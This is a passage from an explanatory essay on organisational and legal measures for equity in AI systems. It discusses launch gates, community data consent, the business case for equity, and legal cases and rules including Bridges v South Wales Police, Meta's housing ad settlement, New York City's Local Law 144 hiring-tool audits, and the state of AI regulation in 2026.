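A company could do some of this research as it introduces a rule. Suppose it chooses half of its speech products at random and applies a launch gate to them a year before the rest. At the start, the average gap between groups is 10 percentage points in both halves. After a year, it has fallen to 5 points for the products with the gate and 8 points for the others. The others improved by 2 points without a gate, perhaps because of better technology, so the gate's estimated effect is 3 points, not 5. The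 company would need enough products to rule out chance and would need to check that engineers had not moved from one half to the other.

Ahlawat and colleagues also suggest a simpler measure, counting how often managers approve products that exceed a bias threshold. If 20 updates exceed the threshold in a year and managers approve 15 of them, the gate is stopping only a quarter of the updates it should. A low number of failures is harder to interpret. Teams may have repaired their products before the review, as the company intended, or they may have learned which tests are easy to pass.

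### Giving communities a say

All six proposals leave the final decision to the company. Cunningham and colleagues, who surveyed people producing language data, argue that equity also requires the consent of the communities whose speech and writing companies use. They call for structural reforms that support practitioners who do equity work, hold organisations accountable at every stage, and give affected communities a continuing role.

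A company could make equity an organisational duty through a community advisory board. One survey respondent proposed a board to bring Indigenous ideas of health into medical language technology. Google, Meta and Microsoft already have boards of outside experts, but Cunningham and colleagues write that these rarely include experts from the language communities that the technology has harmed most. They also recommend data trusts and co-operatives, in which a community owns its data collectively and decides who may use them. Howard University owns the speech recordings it gathered with Google, which is a step towards this, although the owner is a university rather than the community itself.

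Without such arrangements, they warn, companies may engage in "diversity-washing", superficial efforts at inclusion that hide who holds power. Suppose the voice assistant's company needs more African American English in its training data. It could copy speech from public videos or generate artificial recordings that imitate Black speakers. Its data would look more diverse, its error rates might fall, and a fairness check would show an improvement, although none of the speakers had agreed to take part or would share in the benefits. For this reason, many participants in the study distrusted efforts that treated diversity as a checklist item.

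These proposals would take some control away from companies. A community could refuse consent, and a team may then lack the data it needs to make its product work for that community. It is also unclear who could speak for the millions of people who use African American English, some of whom would probably welcome a better recogniser however the company built it. Cunningham and colleagues did not test an advisory board or a data trust, and they say a deeper analysis of workplace structures was beyond their study. They therefore base their case for reform more on argument and earlier research than on their own survey.

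### Whether equity has to pay

All these measures cost money, so their supporters often argue that they will pay for themselves. Microsoft wrote in its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* that building trustworthy AI is "good for business". The company has an obvious interest in this claim, but some practitioners agree. Several product managers told Ahlawat and colleagues that a lack of ethics work held back innovation, because companies could not release new models safely without that work. Another worried that racial bias in how a platform paid its creators would damage customers' trust and slow the product's growth.

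Reputation can be a stronger argument for responsible AI than sales. Some practitioners in the study by Rakova and colleagues asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Several interviewees said reputational risk was their leaders' biggest reason for supporting responsible AI.

Critics reply that a company that takes up equity work for profit will do only the work that is profitable. A product manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that if there was no near-term legal risk and fairness would seriously hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today." An engineer wanted to promote better local civic content, but the product team resisted because this "little sliver of content" would not affect its main goals. Protecting a company's reputation can even harm the people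 equity work is meant to help. To avoid offensive output, a team may block words that describe certain identities, which can make those groups disappear from the product.

Whether a repair is profitable can depend on the size of the group it helps. Suppose the voice assistant has a million users, each worth $20 a year in profit, and closing the error gap would cost $200,000. If 5% of users speak African American English and a tenth of them stay because of the repair, the company keeps 5,000 customers and gains $100,000 a year, so the repair pays for itself in two years. For a group whose members are served just as badly but make up only 0.5% of users, the same repair would bring in $10,000 a year and take 20 years to pay for itself.

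The two sides are partly discussing different decisions. Profit may be a good enough reason for executives to adopt a launch gate, because avoiding one scandal could pay for many reviews, but judging each repair by its profit will keep excluding the smallest groups. A company could adopt the gate for commercial reasons and then apply it without asking whether every repair makes money. But executives who adopted a rule because it was profitable can drop it when profits fall. The people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed found legal requirements more persuasive than any commercial argument. One said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, it would "override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement."

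## Laws that make equity a legal duty

A legal requirement can give a reluctant executive a financial reason to fund equity work, because neglecting it can lead to a fine. The repair to the voice assistant costs $200,000 but brings in only $10,000 a year, because the group it helps is so small. Suppose a law set a $1 million fine for failing to make the repair. If the company thinks it has a 50% chance of getting caught, the expected fine is $500,000, and the repair is cheaper. If it thinks the chance is 1%, the expected fine is $10,000, and it saves money by ignoring the law. A large fine therefore has little effect without inspectors to detect violations.

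A law can also specify which body is responsible for equity and set a deadline that a product team can't move. It binds competitors too, so a company that takes time to work on equity doesn't lose customers to one that skips this work and launches first. Whistleblowers can also report breaches of the law. Voluntary company standards can do some of this, but only while executives support them.

### How managers respond to news of regulation

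Even the prospect of a law may change managers' plans. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised online survey of more than a thousand US managers. Some managers read about a proposed law that would make large firms assess their own AI systems. Others read about the agency that regulates their industry, about California's data privacy law, or about existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights. A control group read none of this.

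The managers then divided an imaginary AI budget between six kinds of spending. On average they gave about 15% to developing an AI strategy, which in this study includes dealing with ethical issues. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?* reports that every description except the one of the privacy law raised this share by two to three percentage points. Most of the increase came out of spending on training employees to use AI and buying AI software. Managers also planned to hire more managers but no more technical workers, who are usually the ones who can run a fairness check.

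All four descriptions of regulation made managers rate safety as more important. The effect on their concern about bias and discrimination was less consistent, and the researchers suggest that managers respond more readily to problems they can measure. All four descriptions also lowered the number of business processes in which managers planned to use AI, which had averaged about 3.4. The trade-off between ethical concern and adoption was sharper in smaller firms.

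The experiment measured managers' intentions rather than their actions, and a bigger strategy budget might pay for lawyers and no fairness checks. A reminder of existing law changed the strategy budget about as much as news of a proposed law, so some managers had probably not been thinking about duties they already had. Deng and colleagues advise policymakers to use rules that companies expect to get them to build up staff and skills early.

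### Britain's equality duty and police facial recognition

The public sector equality duty, in the Equality Act 2010, requires British public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The duty grew out of the 1999 inquiry that found institutional racism in the police investigation of the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager. Until then the law had mostly dealt with people who could be proved to have discriminated, whereas the new duty made public bodies look for problems in advance.

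South Wales Police faced a legal challenge under that duty after it began using live facial recognition in 2017. Its cameras scanned the faces of people in public places, and software compared them with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged two of these deployments. He argued under the equality duty that the force had never established whether the software was biased, though he did not claim that it was. He lost at first, then won on appeal in August 2020, partly on privacy grounds.

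South Wales Police had written only one equality assessment, in April 2017. The Court of Appeal rejected the force's three further arguments in its defence in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020).

| What the force relied on | Why the court found it insufficient |
|---|---|
| An officer reviewed every match before anyone acted on it | People also misidentify strangers, and the review gave the force no information about bias in the software |
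| An officer's figures on 290 alerts showed no bias | The figures left out everyone who passed the cameras without triggering an alert |
| The manufacturer said its training data were balanced | It would not release the details, and the force could not delegate its duty |

The force could not tell which group had the higher false alert rate, because it protected privacy by deleting the faces of passers-by who did not match. Of the 208 false alerts, 98.5% were for white people, which is about 205 alerts for white people and three for everyone else. If the cameras had scanned 41,000 white people and 3,000 others, the false alert rates would be 0.5% and 0.1%, so the software would be worse for white people. If they had scanned the same number of white people but only 300 others, the rate for others would be 1%, twice the rate for white people.

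In the same figures, about 82% of alerts for women were false, against 66% for men, but the officer discounted this difference. Many of the false alerts for women involved two people whose features were so generic that the software matched them unusually often. This may fully explain the difference, but the officer was not an expert in the software, and nobody had tested the explanation.

The judges accepted that there was no evidence of bias in this product, but thought that relying on that "put the cart before the horse", since the duty exists to make an authority look for such evidence. They also said the duty continues for as long as the policy does, applies to trials, and is "not a question of ticking boxes". An authority that lacks relevant information must take reasonable steps to get it.

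The court also did not accept commercial secrecy as an excuse, although it found the manufacturer's position understandable. This puts pressure on a part of the supply chain where usually no one takes responsibility. The equality duty doesn't bind the manufacturer, which is a private company, but a public body that can't get the data or test the product itself may not be able to use it lawfully. A supplier that refuses to cooperate could therefore lose customers.

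The duty governs only how an authority reaches a decision. A force that tested its software, found a gap and weighed it seriously could satisfy the duty and keep using the software, though it might then break the separate ban on indirect discrimination. Bridges's only remedy was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, and the court imposed no fine.

Even so, the force stopped using live facial recognition and, together with London's Metropolitan Police, commissioned tests from the National Physical Laboratory, the British government's measurement laboratory. The judgment also led to changes in the national surveillance camera code and the force's own policies, according to Open Rights Group's *South Wales Police state their case for using facial recognition*. The force resumed using the technology in April 2023, after what ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition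 cameras* (2023) described as a finding that the software could operate without bias.

That finding depends on the threshold the police set. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score between zero and one, and a score at or above the threshold counts as a match. Computer Weekly reported that the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between demographic groups at 0.6. At 0.58 and 0.56 there were more false matches, and they disproportionately affected Black people. By 2025 the force was using 0.64, according to Biometric Update (2025). The duty therefore led to a test that gave the force a threshold it could apply every day, but only nearly six years after the first deployment.

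### Meta's housing advertisements

The US Justice Department went further with Meta and set numerical targets for the outcome. Advertisers on Facebook choose who is eligible to see an advertisement, but Meta's software selects which of those people see it. In June 2022 the department sued, claiming that for housing advertisements this selection relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. It also claimed disparate impact, under which a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms one group without adequate justification. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled the same month.

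According to the U.S. Department of Justice's page about the case, the fine was $115,054, the legal maximum but a trivial sum for Meta, which took in that much roughly every half minute that year. The pressure came from the settlement's deadline. If the two sides did not agree on targets, the settlement would lapse after 31 December 2022 and the lawsuit would resume. They told the court on 9 January 2023 that they had a deal, and by then Meta had built a new system to meet it.

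The targets use a measure called variance. For each advertisement, Meta compares each group's share of the eligible audience with its share of impressions (showings of the advertisement). Variance is half the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose the eligible shares are 60% white, 20% Hispanic, 15% Black and 5% other, and the actual shares are 68%, 16%, 11% and 5%. The differences are 8, 4, 4 and 0 percentage points, so the variance is 8%. For the shares to match, 8% of impressions would have to go to different groups.

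Meta then had to keep variance below two thresholds, 10% and 5%, for rising percentages of housing advertisements. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the targets below, for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, and the results for May to August 2024.

| Share of advertisements within the threshold | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 onwards | Result, August 2024 |
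|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The outside reviewer was Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid and the Justice Department approved. Every four months, Guidehouse recalculated the results from Meta's totals for each advertisement, and in 2024 its results matched Meta's exactly. It also created a data set of 10 million imaginary users to check that Meta's method worked as described. But it did not have records of individual impressions from the real advertisements, so it mostly checked Meta's arithmetic.

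Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system without relying on Meta's figures. They bought pairs of identical advertisements and labelled one of each pair as housing, which switches the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10% with the system off and below 10% with it on. They had to estimate the eligible shares from the audiences the system produced, which makes it look somewhat better than it is, but the improvement was probably too large for this to explain it.

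The same experiments found losses that the official reports never covered. With the system on, an advertisement reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the advertiser paid 12% more for each person reached. The system adjusts how much an advertisement bids for each viewer, and the adjustments are paid for from the advertiser's budget. In four of six tests of one advertisement, both of the groups compared saw less of it. These losses resulted from how Meta chose to comply, since Imana and colleagues reached more people in every group, at a lower cost than Meta's method, by splitting the budget between groups in advance.

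The measure has gaps. It counts impressions, not people, so showing an advertisement once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. It also gives every advertisement the same weight, however many impressions it receives. Meta could therefore meet the 81% target for race while exempting the largest 19% of advertisements. In a sample of political advertisements that Imana and colleagues used as a stand-in, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. They show that the settlement allowed such an exemption, but not that Meta used it.

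Small groups get the least protection. In the earlier example, Black users make up 15% of the eligible audience. If their share of impressions fell to 5% and the white share rose to 70%, the variance would be exactly 10%. The advertisement would pass, even though Black users would have lost two-thirds of their share.

Meta also volunteered to use the system for job and credit advertisements, but did not agree to targets for them. Imana and colleagues ran an advertisement for a hair product under the housing, job and credit labels. About 60–65% of its audience was Black with the system off, compared with 43–44% under the housing label. Under the job and credit labels the figure was 55–60%, much closer to the result with the system off. The test used one advertisement shown to three audiences, but it is a rare comparison of the same company using the same technology with and without a legal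 target.

Meta's settlement with the Justice Department ended on 27 June 2026, along with its targets, the reviewer's role and the court's supervision. Meta may have kept the system running at full strength for housing ads, but it no longer has to prove that it has. The Justice Department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists no reviewer's report later than the one covering August 2024.

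Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against Meta, told ProPublica in 2022 that removing algorithmic bias had never been a question of feasibility. "It's a question of will," he said. Meta built the system in about six months once the lawsuit depended on it, which supports his view. The fall in reach suggests that it was partly a question of design too. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) recommends that platforms ask users which housing, job and credit advertisements they want to see, instead of having software guess what is relevant.

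### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 covers private employers directly, but requires much less of them. Since enforcement began in July 2023, employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance.

The audit reports an impact ratio for each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 60 of 200 white applicants and 24 of 200 Black applicants, the rates are 30% and 12%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

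Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 has no such threshold, so the employer in the example can publish its ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other laws still prohibit discrimination. Local Law 144 also doesn't require the audit to check for bias against disabled or older applicants.

Few employers appear to publish audits or notices. In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because the law applies only when a tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and the city's rules define this narrowly. An employer can decide that it needs no audit because a recruiter's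 opinion counts for more than the tool's score, and people outside the company cannot easily check whether that is true.

An employer with bad results also has a reason not to publish them, because any rejected applicant who wants to sue could use a ratio of 0.40 as evidence. An employer that doesn't publish risks a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day counts as a separate violation, so if the city notices, the fines for a year could in theory exceed $500,000.

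New York City seldom enforces its law on automated hiring tools. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years, and that the city's helpline had misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Relying on complaints was likely to fail because a rejected applicant who never received a notice has no way to know that a tool was involved.

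### Europe, Colorado and Washington in December 2026

Broader laws were supposed to be in force by now. Most of them have been delayed, narrowed or left without an enforcer.

| Law | What it asks for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Developers must examine their data for bias and manage risks to people's rights | Negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the start from August 2026 to December 2027 |
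| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Developers and users must take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | The state replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that starts in January 2027 |
| US federal law on disparate impact | Employers, landlords and others must justify practices that disproportionately harm a group | The main statutes remain, but federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the concept |

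The European dates apply to stand-alone systems for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring. For high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties begin in August 2028. Once the duties apply, a breach could cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to large firms. The Act also eases a practical obstacle to fairness checks by letting developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they need it to find and correct bias.

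Colorado's original law came closest to making equity a general duty for American companies. It would have required employers, lenders and others to assess their systems' impact every year, and it defined discrimination to include unequal effects as well as unequal treatment. Companies objected to the cost, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law, with the Justice Department's support. The law that replaced it drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments. Companies will mainly have to tell people when an automated system is involved in an important decision, explain unfavourable results, and let people correct their data and ask for human review.

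At the federal level, President Trump signed an executive order in April 2025 that told agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allows. The agency that enforces employment discrimination law then closed its pending disparate-impact cases, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed the concept from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. The Supreme Court accepted it for housing in 2015. Private individuals can still sue, and applicants over 40 are doing so in a large case against Workday, which sells hiring software. If the Justice Department follows the order, it is unlikely to bring a case like the one against Meta today, at least on the ground of disparate impact.

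### The argument over unequal outcomes

The administration objects to disparate impact on principle. According to the 2025 order, the concept presumes unlawful discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups, even if nobody intended it and everyone had the same opportunity. The administration argues that businesses then protect themselves by considering race and balancing their numbers, which it regards as discrimination in itself and a departure from merit. In a second order, in December 2025, it applied this reasoning to AI and warned that Colorado's law might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects.

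Supporters answer that software has no intentions, so a law that banned only deliberate discrimination would miss most of the harm software does. They add that the concept doesn't ban unequal outcomes. An employer can defend a test that selects fewer people from one group by showing that it measures something the job needs, but the employer may still lose if a less harmful test would work as well.

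How employers respond depends largely on how hard that defence is to make. Suppose 60% of one group and 45% of another pass a fair test for a typing job, giving an impact ratio of 0.75. If proving the test's value costs $20,000, the employer will probably keep the test and pay for the proof. If it costs $2 million and might fail, the employer has a strong incentive to pass a few more people from the second group regardless of how they type, which is what the administration fears. But if nobody can challenge the test, the employer has no reason to check whether it measures anything useful.

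This objection largely doesn't apply to Bridges' case, because the equality duty required the police to find out whether their software was biased, not to equalise anything. It applies more to Meta's settlement, which set targets by sex and race. The software that adjusts bids in Meta's system isn't given any individual's race, but the system is still meant to change the racial make-up of an audience.

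Businesses that oppose these laws mostly object to the cost, and the experiment on managers partly supports their objection. If regulation leads small firms to adopt less AI, it protects large firms from competition. Regulation could even reduce equity where the AI would have been less biased than the people it replaced.

### Symbolic compliance

Companies can also put in place what a rule asks for, such as committees and documents, without changing decisions or outcomes, which worries people who want strong laws. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described this symbolic compliance in a 1992 study of how 346 American organisations had responded to civil rights law. The law was vague about what employers had to do and emphasised procedure, so they demonstrated good faith by setting up equal opportunity offices and writing anti-discrimination policies. Outsiders could see these measures, and managers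 didn't have to change how they ran the business.

Edelman and colleagues later examined about a thousand federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999. Judges had become more likely to treat the existence of such offices and policies as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. This goes beyond the decoupling of policy from results inside a company, because the courts had in effect let employers decide what the law meant.

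The legal scholar Ari Waldman found the same pattern in how technology companies responded to privacy law. Companies appointed privacy officers, trained staff and completed impact assessments, while engineers designed products with little regard for privacy. Some of the outside assessments that regulators required relied heavily on what the company said about itself. Guidehouse's reliance on Meta's totals is a milder case of this.

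Local Law 144 is the most open to symbolic compliance, because it requires only a published audit, and an employer can comply fully without changing anything. Most employers in the student survey hadn't published an audit, either because the law did not cover them or because they saw no risk in ignoring it.

Meta did better, at least for housing. The settlement specified a result, dates and a court that could enforce them, so Meta could not have complied just by adding committees or training. But Meta complied with the measure as written, and fewer people saw the advertisements. A target based on the number of people reached in each group, with a rule that no group's number may fall, would have been harder to meet by showing the advertisements to fewer people. Deng and colleagues support this approach more generally, asking regulators to put substantive accountability ahead of procedural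 compliance.

Britain's equality duty looks like the kind of law Edelman warned about, because it is vague and concerns procedure. The first court to hear Bridges' claim accepted the force's 2017 assessment as proof of due regard, which is roughly what Edelman would have predicted. The Court of Appeal instead asked what the force actually knew about its software. That question led to real tests, but getting a court to ask it took a determined claimant, an appeal and nearly two years of litigation.
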